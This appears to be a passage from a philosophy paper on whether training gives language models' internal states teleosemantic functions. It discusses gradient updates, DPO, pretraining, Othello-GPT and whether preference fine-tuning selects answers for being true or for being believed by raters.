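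Roloff quotes a case of Garson's that closely resembles gradient training. In an octopus, a nerve cell that responds to crabs has two synapses of equal strength, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks a crab and gets hurt, and the pain inhibits the first synapse, so next time the octopus will probably retreat. Garson holds that the second synapse now has the function of causing retreat from crabs. If he is right, a connection that training strengthened because it led to right answers probably has a function too, unless one of the differences between octopuses and language models matters.

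### One network and no offspring

The obvious difference from evolution is that fine-tuning adjusts one model, whereas evolution works on a population of animals, some of which leave more offspring than others.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation does not need a population. Suppose a lock has 23 wheels of letters and one combination that opens it. If all the wheels spin once a second, finding the right combination takes about 10^25 years on average. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. This process involves only one lock, which has no descendants. Arthur gives three conditions for such a process: the system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state is similar to the last in how long it tends to persist. A neural network in training meets them, because its parameters keep changing,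 they change less as the loss approaches its minimum, and each step is small.

The worked example shows the same slowing down. The push on the "Canberra" logit is 0.24 when p is 0.6, but only about 0.05 when p reaches 0.95. In the simplest biological model, which Arthur also uses, a favoured variant with frequency p and advantage s spreads at the rate sp(1 − p), which is also 0.24 if s is 1 and p is 0.6. The match is not entirely a coincidence, but the two quantities are different. The biological formula gives the rate at which a frequency changes, whereas here it gives the push on a logit, and the probability changes in proportion to the square of that push.

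Arthur's theory explains how complex adaptations can arise, but a theory of content must specify which processes give things functions. Arthur includes neural networks "mostly to stimulate ideas". So the lock example removes one reason for denying that training is selection, but it does not show that a single adjusted system has functions.

Another reply looks for a population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the network's random initial weights as the source of variation, and gradient descent as the process that amplifies useful patterns among them. But if training only picked from patterns present at the start, it would resemble what Arthur calls a sieve, which lets small beads through and holds back large ones. Arthur doesn't count sieves as cumulative selection, because they produce no new variation. This objection is especially relevant to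 preference fine-tuning, which largely reweights answers the model was already disposed to give.

Garson also has to deal with sieves, because differential retention seems to be everywhere. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. He replies that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Rocks in a pile do affect each other, because they grind together, so for this case Garson borrows a measure called linkage, which is the number of pairs whose members affect each other's chances of survival, divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only neighbours affect each other, which gives 18 pairs out of 45, or a linkage of 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre in a newborn rat have a linkage close to 1, because only one will remain.

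The possible answers to a question do well on this measure. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one lowers the combined probability of the others. The dispositions to answer "Canberra" and "Sydney" therefore compete as the rat's synapses do, even if fine-tuning adds no new answers.

Roloff is not persuaded by Garson's theory. He argues that its defenders still lack a workable notion of a population, and that functions acquired by mere persistence would be marginal at best because they explain less than functions acquired by reproduction. If he is right, a defender of the argument from fine-tuning would do better to meet Millikan's demand for copies.

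A network may easily pass Millikan's test for being a copy of its earlier self. After an update, its parameters resemble the earlier ones because of what the earlier ones were, and if those had been different, the new ones would have been different too. Roloff notes that Millikan herself allowed that the Earth's position and velocity "reproduce" from one year to the next in this sense. On her view, the Earth's motion still has no function, because nothing selected it. So a network, too, must meet the further requirement of selection before it has functions.

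Millikan's theory also allows derived functions. As Garson describes them, the brain's general ability to rearrange its synapses evolved because it helped animals adapt, and each new arrangement inherits a function from that ability. Similarly, one might say that developers keep using preference fine-tuning because it produces answers people prefer, and that the states it shapes inherit their functions from the method. Garson finds this kind of explanation roundabout for brains. It has a further drawback for language models, because the inherited function would be to produce preferred answers, which need not be true.

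### Directed changes

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the organism, but a gradient points towards higher reward. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial disanalogy with natural selection but argue that it doesn't matter. They say that in both cases an optimisation process gives a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Arthur makes a similar point with selective breeding, where we still speak of selection even though people control the variation.

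They seem right that randomness is not essential, but a clear goal is not enough for a teleosemanticist. Selected functions depend on past effects, and an architect's drawing serves a clear goal before anyone has built anything. The worry is that gradients might install a useful connection that has not yet had any effects. If someone worked out the best parameters with pencil and paper and typed them in, no earlier success of those parameters would explain why they were there.

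In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces an answer before any reward for it exists, so the trial is blind in the relevant sense. The reward depends on the answer, and the gradient divides the credit among the parameters. If K had been inactive on every question, its connection would have received a push of 0 × 0.24 = 0. The connection grew because K was active on occasions when "yes" earned the reward.

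If the connection from K starts at exactly zero, K has had no effect on the answers through it before the first update strengthens it. That update happens because K correlated with the right answer, not because of anything K did. This resembles what Dretske called recruitment, in which learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what it indicates. From the second step on, the connection helps produce rewarded answers, and further updates strengthen it while it does so. A strict selectionist can say that the connection has no function at the first step and begins to acquire one at the second.

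### What persists and what represents

Goldstein and Levinstein locate representation in activations, which exist only while the model is processing a particular text. But when they discuss teleosemantics, they assign functions to configurations of weights, the parameters that remain after training. This looks like a gap in their argument, because they assign the function to the weights while the activations are supposed to have the content.

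The same problem arises in biology, and Millikan's theory has an answer to it. A child's left arm is not a copy of its parents' left arms, because the child would still have been born with one if both parents had lost theirs in childhood. Hearts are not copied either. The genes are copied, and hearts belong to a second kind of family, whose members are alike because copied genes produced them in performing the genes' own function. The frog's visual state, like an activation, lasts only a moment and leaves no descendants, but an inherited mechanism produces it. In a language model, the weights would be the lasting mechanism, and K would be a type of state that they produce.

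For this to work, K after an update must in some sense be the same type of state as K before it. We can identify hearts by their anatomy and ancestry. In a network, every update can shift the pattern slightly, and after thousands of updates the activations that respond to capitals might look quite different. Roloff grants that types need not depend on reproduction, and suggests that for things that persist without reproducing, we could use the properties that recur in the same individual over time. The penalty for straying from the starting model may keep many patterns recognisable, but it applies to the probabilities of answers, so it supports claims about the states only indirectly.

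### By-products

A gradient update changes a huge number of parameters at once, so one might suspect that training keeps useless states along with useful ones, and that we cannot say which of them it selected *for* what they do.

This problem is worse for evolution. A frog survives or dies as a whole, yet biologists still distinguish its heart's function, pumping blood, from the thumping sound it makes. In gradient training, each parameter has its own gradient, which measures how much a small change in that parameter alone would alter the expected reward. If a parameter makes no difference to the answers, its gradient is zero.

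By-products that do make a difference are more troublesome. Suppose a third state, B, responds to whether a city's name often appears near the word "embassy". It is active for 80% of the capitals in the training questions and 20% of the other cities. At the outset its connection to "yes" gets an average push of

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.24 = +0.072

which is more than half of what K gets. B tracks a pattern in text, and training strengthens it anyway.

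But this need not last. Suppose that after more training the model says "yes" 98% of the time when K and B are both active, and 15% of the time when only B is. The gradients p(1 − p) in these two cases are about 0.020 and 0.128, and B's push becomes

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.020 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.128 ≈ −0.005

Training is now weakening B. The model has almost nothing left to learn about the capitals for which both states are active, while cities with many embassies that are not capitals still cause errors. B is weakening because K has taken over its role, much as the kittens' open eyes displaced the covered ones. Hebb's rule lacked this kind of competition between states.

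This kind of competition requires questions on which the two states differ in activity. If B were active for exactly the same cities as K, the two connections would receive the same update at every step, and training could not favour the one that tracks capitals. So whether training selects for tracking the facts depends on which questions it includes.

### Nothing at stake

A frog that keeps snapping at pellets starves, but a language model that answers "Sydney" continues to exist with some of its parameters changed. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that selection must have kept a state because its information helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". Read literally, this requirement is a problem for their own argument, because accurate answers during training preserve certain arrangements inside the model, not the model itself.

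The requirement is probably too strong for biology as well. Garson's theory requires a trait to have lasted better than its rivals, but not to have benefited the organism. He suspects that the theory extends even to selfish DNA, stretches of the genome that duplicate and reinsert themselves. A defender of the argument should therefore say that a state gets its function from whatever explains why that state persisted.

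An opponent could reply that trial-and-error learning in animals, unlike training, gets its standard of success from evolution. Food works as a reward for an animal because its ancestors needed to eat, whereas the standard for a language model comes from its developers and raters. If a process confers functions only when its standard of success has a biological origin, fine-tuning either confers none or does so only through people's intentions. But Garson's argument gives no reason to accept this extra condition, since the reward explains why the octopus retreats from crabs regardless of how pain originated.

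### The tuned thermostat

If the standard is this low, simpler devices may meet it. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, a device that keeps a quantity such as temperature near a target by responding to the error, its past total and its rate of change. Engineers choose the controller's settings because those settings guide successful behaviour, and a person judges success for both the controller and the language model.

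Garson's condition on populations does not exclude such devices. Suppose someone tries one thermostat setting after another and keeps the one that holds the room at 20 degrees. The dial can be in only one position at a time, so the settings compete for a single place, as the rat's synapses do. The restriction to biological traits might exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude language models.

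Garson reports that the philosopher Tim Lewens thought it a waste of time to look for a principled line between genuine functions and "as-if" ones, because so much sorting goes on in nature. On that view, language models have functions about as much as pebbles on a beach do, so appealing to those functions would do little to establish an objective standard of error.

It seems better to accept that even a thermostat can have functions. Having a function is not enough for having content, and keeping a dial at one setting gives no function to a state that varies with the temperature. But suppose a thermostat tuned itself, and came to rely on one of several internal signals because that signal tracked the temperature of the room. It would not be absurd to say that the signal was about the room's temperature, and was wrong when someone held a match to the thermostat. The claim about language models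 is similarly modest, since it does not imply that they understand anything. Anyone who denies that the thermostat's signal could be about temperature has a reason to reject teleosemantics in general, not only its application to language models.

### Stored pairs and sampled answers

In the cases discussed so far, the model learned from answers it produced itself. DPO trains the model on stored pairs of answers, and another model or a person may have written both. Training can therefore raise the probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" even if the model being trained has never produced either answer.

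For one-word answers like these, with β = 1, the first DPO update pushes the "Canberra" logit by +0.5 and the "Sydney" logit by −0.5, whatever the model's starting probabilities. When the model learned by trial and error from sampled answers, the push was p(1 − p), where p is its probability of saying "Canberra". A model that said "Canberra" only 1% of the time would then get a push of about 0.01, because it would hardly ever earn the reward, but under DPO it would still get 0.5.

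This makes DPO look less like the octopus and the crab and more like learning from someone else's example. Garson, citing Justine Kingsbury, notes that an animal can learn by modelling its behaviour on another's without anything like selection. If DPO were this kind of learning, the argument would have a problem, because Coelho Mollo and Millière use DPO as their main example.

Selection still has something to act on, because the program computes the loss by running the model on the question with each stored answer, so the model's internal states occur and affect the probabilities. In the yes/no example, K would be active while the model processed "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", and its connection to "yes" would get a push of 1 × 0.5. Once that connection has some strength, K raises the probability of the better answer, and later updates preserve or adjust the connection based on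 that effect.

Millikan's definition requires that a thing's ancestors actually performed the function. Under DPO, there may be no ancestors that made the model give true answers, but there are many that made true answers more probable than false ones. This second function still depends on how the world is, provided that the stored preferences follow the facts, so DPO can support the argument if the states' function is described in this way. The difference shrinks when the pairs consist of answers that the model itself gave before fine-tuning. Its states then did help to produce the answers that the raters judged, although all the trials came before any of the learning.

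## Whether next-token prediction alone gives internal states functions

In pretraining, as in DPO, the model learns from text it does not write. If selection can work through stored pairs of answers, it can presumably work through stored sentences too. In that case, a model's states may already be connected with the world before preference fine-tuning.

The question of whether pretraining gives internal states any teleofunction needs a different answer from the question of whether it gives them a world-involving one. A state with a world-involving teleofunction could be wrong because of how things are in Australia, for example, and not only because of which word comes next.

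### Functions within language

Suppose, as before, that the training text continues "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and that the model currently gives "Canberra" a probability p of 0.6. In pretraining, the average push on the "Canberra" logit is the difference between the two figures:

0.7 − p = 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1

Pretraining updates, like DPO updates, strengthen and preserve the connection from any internal state that makes the favoured tokens more probable. So anyone who thinks DPO gives internal states functions should think pretraining does too.

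Some of these functions clearly concern only language. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model continuing "I ate these". It should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple", and if researchers edit the state that marks the phrase as plural, the probability of "apple" should rise. Training plausibly kept such a state because it helped predict noun endings. The state would be in error if it marked "these" as singular, but only because of the sentence's grammar, regardless of whether anyone ate an apple.

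So the answer to the first question seems to be yes. The dispute is about the second.

### The argument that prediction stays within language

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that language models cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots were better placed because they might come to share people's concepts by using language with them. Grindrod, who agrees with the conclusion about pretraining, reports that Butlin has since changed his position.

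Grindrod supports the verdict with a thought experiment about a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would probably learn to predict it well, and could produce new text with the same patterns. So predicting text well does not require any connection with a world outside the text.

That seems right, but prediction may still have such a connection when the text is about something. A pump can circulate water in a fountain, but that isn't evidence about whether hearts are for pumping blood. What training selects for may depend on the material as well as the procedure, and people wrote ordinary text partly in response to the world.

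The problem arises for a real language in Williams's example, where Poland's capital moves to Kraków. Until people write about the move, "Warsaw" remains the best prediction, and pretraining does not select against it. So pretraining seems to involve selection *for* probable continuations and only selection *of* true ones, which are selected because they are probable.

A defender of pretraining could point out that functions come from past selection. Warsaw was the capital during training, and that is why people wrote "Warsaw". A state selected then might have the function of tracking Poland's capital, and the later move to Kraków does not rule this out. The state might just fail to perform its function now, as a frog's state does when it responds to a pellet instead of a fly. The case is more damaging if the capital moves during training, because each later update would favour the city people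 write about, whether or not it is the capital.

### Why it pays to track what lies behind the text

The main argument on the other side is about efficiency. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose there are 190 countries and writers have 50 ways of leading up to the name of a capital. A model that memorised every combination would need 190 × 50 = 9,500 entries, while one that stored each capital once and separately learned to recognise the 50 phrasings would need only 190 + 50 = 240. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pretraining puts strong pressure on a model to track the hidden variables behind the text.

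Lowering a language model's loss is the same task as compressing text better. A good code gives shorter labels to more probable tokens. A token with probability 1/2 takes about one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes about three. The model's loss, measured in bits, is therefore the length of the text after compression.

The loss measures the length of the compressed text, but not how much the model stores to compress it. A big enough network could memorise its training text and have a very low loss. Something else must push the model to find hidden variables, such as its limited size. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models are generally too small to memorise all their training data, so they must predict the missing words some other way.

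There is also some evidence that training can replace memorising with a more general method. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of a network that learned modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. At first the network got every sum in its training set right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. It had learned a method that places the numbers on a circle, and it then lost the parts that had stored individual answers.

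The compression argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not tell us *which* hidden variables a model will track. Suppose that the 70% of passages with "Canberra" come from writers who know the capital, and the 30% with "Sydney" from writers who are mistaken. A model that cannot tell these writers apart has an average loss of

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3) ≈ 0.61

at that word. If earlier sentences reveal which kind of writer it is, a model that picks up on this can bring the loss close to zero. It does so by tracking what the writer believes. Tracking the real capital as well would not help with this word, because both kinds of writer write what they believe.

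So efficiency favours states that track whatever affects the text, which is sometimes a fact about the world but may also be a belief or a habit of style.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a model of what the text describes comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player places a disc, any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs changes colour. A single move can therefore change many squares, and the list of moves does not record these changes.

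In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They trained one version on championship games and another on synthetic ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the synthetic version, which had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had to learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

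Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves reliably. There are too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Researchers tested this directly by choosing one of the four possible opening moves and leaving every game that began with it out of training. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the model did equally well on those games.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate classifier that receives only the model's activations, to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This result alone doesn't show that the model tracks the board, because the activations might simply record the moves, while the probe learns the rules and computes the position from them.

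To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to correspond to a different board. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a comparison. Suppose a bird outside the window has been calling out legal moves in your game, and you find two kinds of seeds on the ground, laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the board and basing its calls on it.

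Nanda and colleagues found a simpler representation of the board. For each square, directions in activation space marked it as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. When they changed a square's representation from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves changed to match.

This way of encoding the board makes sense if prediction selected it, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. The colours matter only because they determine whose discs are whose. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the directions have the function of carrying information about the state of the board, and that their accuracy depends on the actual game.

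Later work has supported the finding that the model's internal states encode the board, but has complicated the account of how the model uses this information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They looked for the board with a method that, unlike the original probe, does not rely on labelled examples, and reached accuracies of up to 99%. The models had also learned very similar features of the board.

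On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein report a finding by Lin and colleagues that Othello-GPT chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules. This may make the model less like a person thinking about the game, but the rules start from board positions, so the finding does not suggest that the model makes no use of the board directions. Vafa and colleagues raise a bigger doubt. Studying navigation and logic puzzles as well as Othello, they found that models can pass the usual tests even if their internal representation of the domain is not very coherent. A state can have the function of tracking a board and do it badly, but the less the model's success depends on the state matching the board, the weaker the reason to give the state that function.

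### Is the board outside the text?

Even if the board directions have a function, that function may not involve the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, who are sympathetic to the idea that models represent things, remark that the rules of Othello are "essentially a kind of language" in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. On this reading, the state that marks a square as "mine" tracks a grammatical feature, much like the state that marks "these" as plural.

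The worry is serious because the list of moves, together with the rules, determines the position. The text therefore never misdescribes the board in the way that a writer who thinks Sydney is the capital misdescribes Australia. The synthetic games did not even need a physical board. So we could say that the state tracks either the board or a complicated property of the list of moves, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two.

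The board and the written record would differ if the record contained mistakes. Suppose someone recording a real game writes "F5" when the player put the disc on F6. The players carry on from the real board, so some later moves may look illegal to anyone following the record. A model trained on many such games would predict better if it could use the later moves to work out where the disc really was. The updates would then favour a state that matched the board and not the record, even though the loss measures only the prediction of text.

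This shows how next-token prediction could select for states that track something outside the text. A single token depends on what someone wrote, but the rest of the text may continue to depend on the thing itself. If a state helps predict the rest because it matches the thing, training can preserve the state because of that match.

### Tracking the world as a means

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar case for pretraining, in reply to critics who call language models "stochastic parrots", systems that only reproduce statistical patterns in their training text. They say that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. A model that has to predict the text of a physics book, for instance, would benefit from some grasp of physics. Training for prediction would then select for the ability to track features of the world.

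Tracking things only as a means to something else doesn't prevent a state from having content. The frog's state also tracks things as a means, since it persisted by helping frogs feed and breed. If states could have content only when selection favoured accuracy for its own sake, animals' states would have none either.

But being useful for prediction is not enough to give a state the function of tracking facts about the world. Williams describes a pretrained model that works out the real capital before adjusting its answer. This model could have a state with the function of tracking capitals, because the state's match with the facts would help explain why the model did well across many kinds of text. A model that relied only on statistics about names would have no such state, even if it predicted equally well.

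Goldstein and Levinstein also mention abilities that no one trained for directly, such as learning a new task from a few examples. These may be good evidence that a model is doing something sophisticated. But a teleosemanticist has a harder time attributing a selected function to an ability if it played no part in training, unless it depends on states that training kept for some related use.

A more general objection is that pretraining connects the model to the world only through text. Once the text is fixed, the facts make no further difference to the loss. This is true, but the objection would apply equally to preference fine-tuning, where the facts make no further difference once the raters' choices are fixed. If most raters had not heard about Kraków, they would prefer "Warsaw". So a defender of the argument from fine-tuning cannot dismiss pretraining just because its connection with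 the world is indirect. The two stages do differ in people's aims, since the ideal judges were trying to pick the true answer, whereas people write for many reasons.

### From board games to open text

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim about pretraining to narrow domains. A game has a fixed set of pieces, and its rules determine which moves are legal. Ordinary text is messier, and they think prediction provides the right kind of learning signal only in some parts of it.

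An intermediate case is text that a hidden process generates according to known probabilities. Goldstein and Levinstein report a study by Shai and colleagues in which the training data came from hidden Markov models, systems that move between unobservable states, each of which makes some outputs more likely than others. Networks trained to predict the outputs developed activations that recorded how probable each hidden state was, given the outputs so far. Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board, these outputs do not determine the hidden state, so the network can only estimate it. The networks also kept information about outputs beyond the next one. Training can favor this because the loss adds up the errors at every position, so information that does not help predict the next output may help predict later ones.

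The mistaken writer provides a similar test in open text. A travel blogger might think that Sydney is Australia's capital, and tracking that belief helps a model predict her next sentence. If she then goes to Sydney to see the national parliament, a model with a state for the real capital can predict that she won't find it there and where she may have to go next. Her text can therefore depend both on what she believes and on what the world is like.

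It is hard to say how much ordinary text is like this. Facts that keep affecting what people do, such as where cities are, leave more traces of this kind than facts that people mostly repeat. That may be why researchers have had some success with geography. In an experiment Williams describes, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions in the activations of two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activation for a city away from its true coordinates, the model became much worse at naming the city's country, and it improved slightly when they pushed the activation towards those coordinates.

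This looks like evidence for a state whose match with the world matters to the model's success. Williams has two reservations. First, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it was true, but for a model with only pretraining the right measure is whether it gave the *probable* answer. This reservation may not change the result much, since the true country is usually also the probable one. Second, they did not compare the effect with that of disturbing the match between the activations and patterns in how people use city names. This reservation is harder to answer, because places near each other also tend to occur together in text.

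The Othello results show that prediction can lead a network to build and use a model of the process behind its data. They don't show how often this happens with the things people write about, or whether the resulting states track those things when the text is misleading.

### Functions that last as long as a prompt

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set up a function of its own. Suppose someone gives a pretrained model the line "Nigeria: Abuja. Brazil: Brasília. Australia:". Both examples name the capital rather than a better-known city, and the model may pick this up and continue with "Canberra". In this process, called in-context learning, none of the model's parameters change.

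According to one theory, the model carries out a kind of training while it processes the prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work by von Oswald and colleagues, who found that networks trained to predict sequences can learn to perform a form of gradient descent within a single pass through the network. On this theory, the model identifies the task that the examples in the prompt share and favors activations that fit it. If the task depends on how the world is, those activations briefly acquire a world-involving function.

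Their example of such a task comes from Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour words along with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen. The numbers provide a standard outside language because they determine what colour appears. Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could give correct values for blues after seeing examples of reds. It also succeeded in a related experiment with directions on a grid, even when the researchers rotated everything so that the right answers no longer matched the ordinary use of "left" and "right".

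The rotated grids show that the examples in the prompt set the standard, whatever it is. If the line had been "Nigeria: Lagos. Brazil: Rio de Janeiro. Australia:", the fitting answer would have been "Sydney". So a prompt gives the model a standard that involves the world only if its writer chose examples that involve the world.

It is also unclear whether anything gets selected. If the network corrects its own errors on the first examples in the prompt and carries the result forward to the last one, that is a very short history of selection. But the model might just recognise a task from its training text and use states it already has for that task. Those states would then have whatever functions pretraining gave them, and the prompt would only activate them. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that there are many theories of in-context learning, and the claim about temporary functions depends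 on which is right.

### What fine-tuning could still add

Suppose that pretraining does sometimes produce a state that tracks capitals. It still makes limited use of that state. The average push on the "Canberra" logit was 0.7 − p, where 0.7 is the share of the text that has "Canberra". If the state raises p to 0.9, the push becomes

0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2

and pretraining weakens the state's influence. The model had become more accurate than its text, which counts as an error in prediction. With rewards of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", the push in fine-tuning is p(1 − p), which is still positive at 0.9:

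0.9 × 0.1 = +0.09

The contrast is greater when most writers are wrong. If only 30% of the text had "Canberra", pretraining would leave the model at 0.3. Fine-tuning on true answers would push it upwards from there by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. (The penalty for straying from the starting model would eventually stop the rise.)

Even if pretraining already gives internal states functions, fine-tuning for accuracy can still contribute. It favours a state's influence on the answer specifically when the truth differs from the usual wording. It can also help on subjects where people mostly repeat one another, since predicting text there does little to train a model to track the facts separately from what people say.

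Søgaard thinks that drawing a line between pretrained and fine-tuned models leads to absurdity. If a pretrained model were already so good that fine-tuning left it unchanged, two identical models could differ in whether their words refer to anything, only because one had been fine-tuned. Since people constantly copy and back up language models, he argues, only some copies would understand language.

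Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, which they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model comes out of pretraining with, by coincidence, exactly the same parameters as another model that has also been fine-tuned. They accept that the lucky model's states have only the content that pretraining could give them. Where a state in the other model owes its content to fine-tuning, the corresponding state in the lucky model has no content.

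Any theory that bases functions on history has to accept some differences of this kind, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. Søgaard's case is less clear, because it depends on why the fine-tuning changed nothing. If the training program would have corrected any change for the worse, it was helping to maintain the model's states, as natural selection maintains a heart that it can no longer improve. If it neither changed nor maintained those states, it selected nothing, and the two models have the same functions.

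The difference is also smaller if pretraining can give states world-involving functions. Both models might then have a state that is about Australia's capital and is wrong if it picks out Sydney, and only the standards of success for their answers would differ.

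## Selected for truth, for helpfulness or for approval

If fine-tuning changes the standard of success for a model's answers, we need to know what the new standard is. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who know the facts and care only about truth, which makes truth the standard. Real raters sometimes get facts wrong, and also want answers to be useful, safe and pleasant to read. So an answer might win a comparison because it is true, because the rater believes it, because it would help the user, or because something else about it appeals to the rater. The argument from fine-tuning works only if truth is among these reasons.

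### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference between selection *for* and selection *of* in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using a child's toy. A closed tube contains balls of several sizes, and discs with holes divide it into levels. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls get all the way down. The smallest balls are all green, and no other balls are. Shaking the tube therefore selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Repainting the balls wouldn't change which ones reach the bottom.

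The answer "Canberra" is true, the rater may believe it, and it has eight letters. To find out which of these properties led the rater to prefer it, we have to ask whether the rater would still have preferred an answer with only some of them.

Williams describes a similar problem for theories based on shared structure. A model's internal states may match one structure only because that structure resembles a second one, and the match with the second explains what the model does. For example, a model's states might pair countries with their real capitals only because they match the pairs raters believe are correct, which are the same for nearly every country.

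### From the fact to the update

In RLHF, the fact that Canberra is the capital reaches the language model in several steps:

1. The rater comes to believe that Canberra is the capital, perhaps from school, a map or a visit.
2. She reads two answers and picks "Canberra", and a program records her choice.
3. Developers train the reward model on the recorded choices, and it comes to give "Canberra" a higher reward than "Sydney".
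4. The training program raises the probability of "Canberra" in the language model.

DPO leaves out the third step, but the fact can still affect the update only through the raters' beliefs. In the earlier DPO example, training favoured a change that made "Canberra" more probable. If the capital had moved to Sydney and the raters had not heard, they would still choose "Canberra", and training would still favour the change. If the capital were still Canberra but the raters shared the common mistaken belief that it is Sydney, they would choose "Sydney", and training would oppose the change.

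In RLHF, what the reward model learned in its own pretraining, rather than from the raters, can also affect how it scores answers to questions that no rater saw. But that information came from what people wrote, and so from what they believed.

Grindrod rejects the argument from fine-tuning because he questions whether the resulting function really involves the world. The length of the causal chain is not the main problem, since he grants that a model's connection with things through other people's language is much like our own connection with many things we talk about.

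*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the chain. Inferentialism is the view that a sentence's meaning depends on which inferences people may draw to and from it, not on a prior relation between words and things. According to the paper, a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback. Since those people can easily distort the truth, nothing guarantees that the model keeps a representational relation with the world. It therefore regards language models as "anti-representationalist" systems, and finds their tendency to invent facts consistent with this.

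But teleosemantics does not require a guarantee, as the vervets' unreliable eagle alarm showed. So the possibility of distortion doesn't show that a model's states fail to represent the world. Whether they represent it depends on how the distortions affected the selection.

### A thousand comparisons

In a hypothetical example, raters compare a true answer and a false answer to each of 1,000 factual questions. They always pick the answer they believe, which is true for 900 of the questions and false for the other 100.

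| | Rater believes the answer | Rater does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | wins 900 out of 900 | wins 0 out of 100 |
| Answer is false | wins 100 out of 100 | wins 0 out of 900 |

Preference fine-tuning seems to select answers for being believed rather than for being true. Raters usually prefer true answers, but once we know whether a rater believes an answer, knowing whether it is true doesn't help us predict whether the rater will prefer it.

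A model might give the true answer to every question, or it might give whatever answer the raters believe. These two policies produce the same answers to 900 of the questions, so they earn the same rewards and lead to the same updates. On the other 100 questions the raters are wrong, and training favours the policy of giving the answer they believe. If the raters had made no mistakes, training would have given neither policy an advantage.

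How the mistakes are distributed also matters. Suppose instead that ten raters judge each of only 100 questions, which again makes 1,000 comparisons, and that they are right 900 times. In one version, nine of the ten raters get each question right, with no pattern in who makes the mistake. In another version, all ten raters are right about 90 questions and wrong about the other ten, because they share misconceptions like the one about Sydney.

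When the mistakes are scattered, raters prefer the true answer to each question nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the true answer's reward is then higher by log 9, or about 2.2. If the two answers start out equally probable and β = 1, the best attainable model gives the true one a probability of 0.9. A model cannot do better by following the individual rater's belief, because the question doesn't indicate which rater will read the answer. So training favours the truth on every question, even though a tenth of the judgements are wrong.

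When the raters share their mistakes, the false answer wins every comparison on ten of the questions. A model can learn to give these false answers if it can predict what the raters will think. It may well be able to, since a model that has read a lot of text could have a state that tracks which city people commonly *take* to be the capital. That state would help it win all 1,000 comparisons, whereas a state that tracked real capitals would help it win only 900.

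To judge whether fine-tuning selects for truth, we need to know both how often raters are right and whether their mistakes follow a pattern that a model could learn.

### Human beliefs as the target

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) concludes that current language models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It holds that activations in a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then "redirects representation toward human beliefs", as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs.

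The claim about pretraining seems too strong. As the misrecorded Othello game showed, predicting text can favour a state because that state matches something behind the text. The claim about fine-tuning is more plausible, because the policy of following the raters' beliefs never lost in the thousand comparisons.

But if a state represents what raters believe about Australia's capital, and they all believe it is Sydney, then the state is correct when it leads the model to answer "Sydney". This is an odd result, and the raters themselves would not accept it. If they learned that the capital is Canberra, they would say that the answer had been wrong and that they had made a mistake in choosing it. They were trying to choose the true answer, and their only way to do that was to choose the one they believed.

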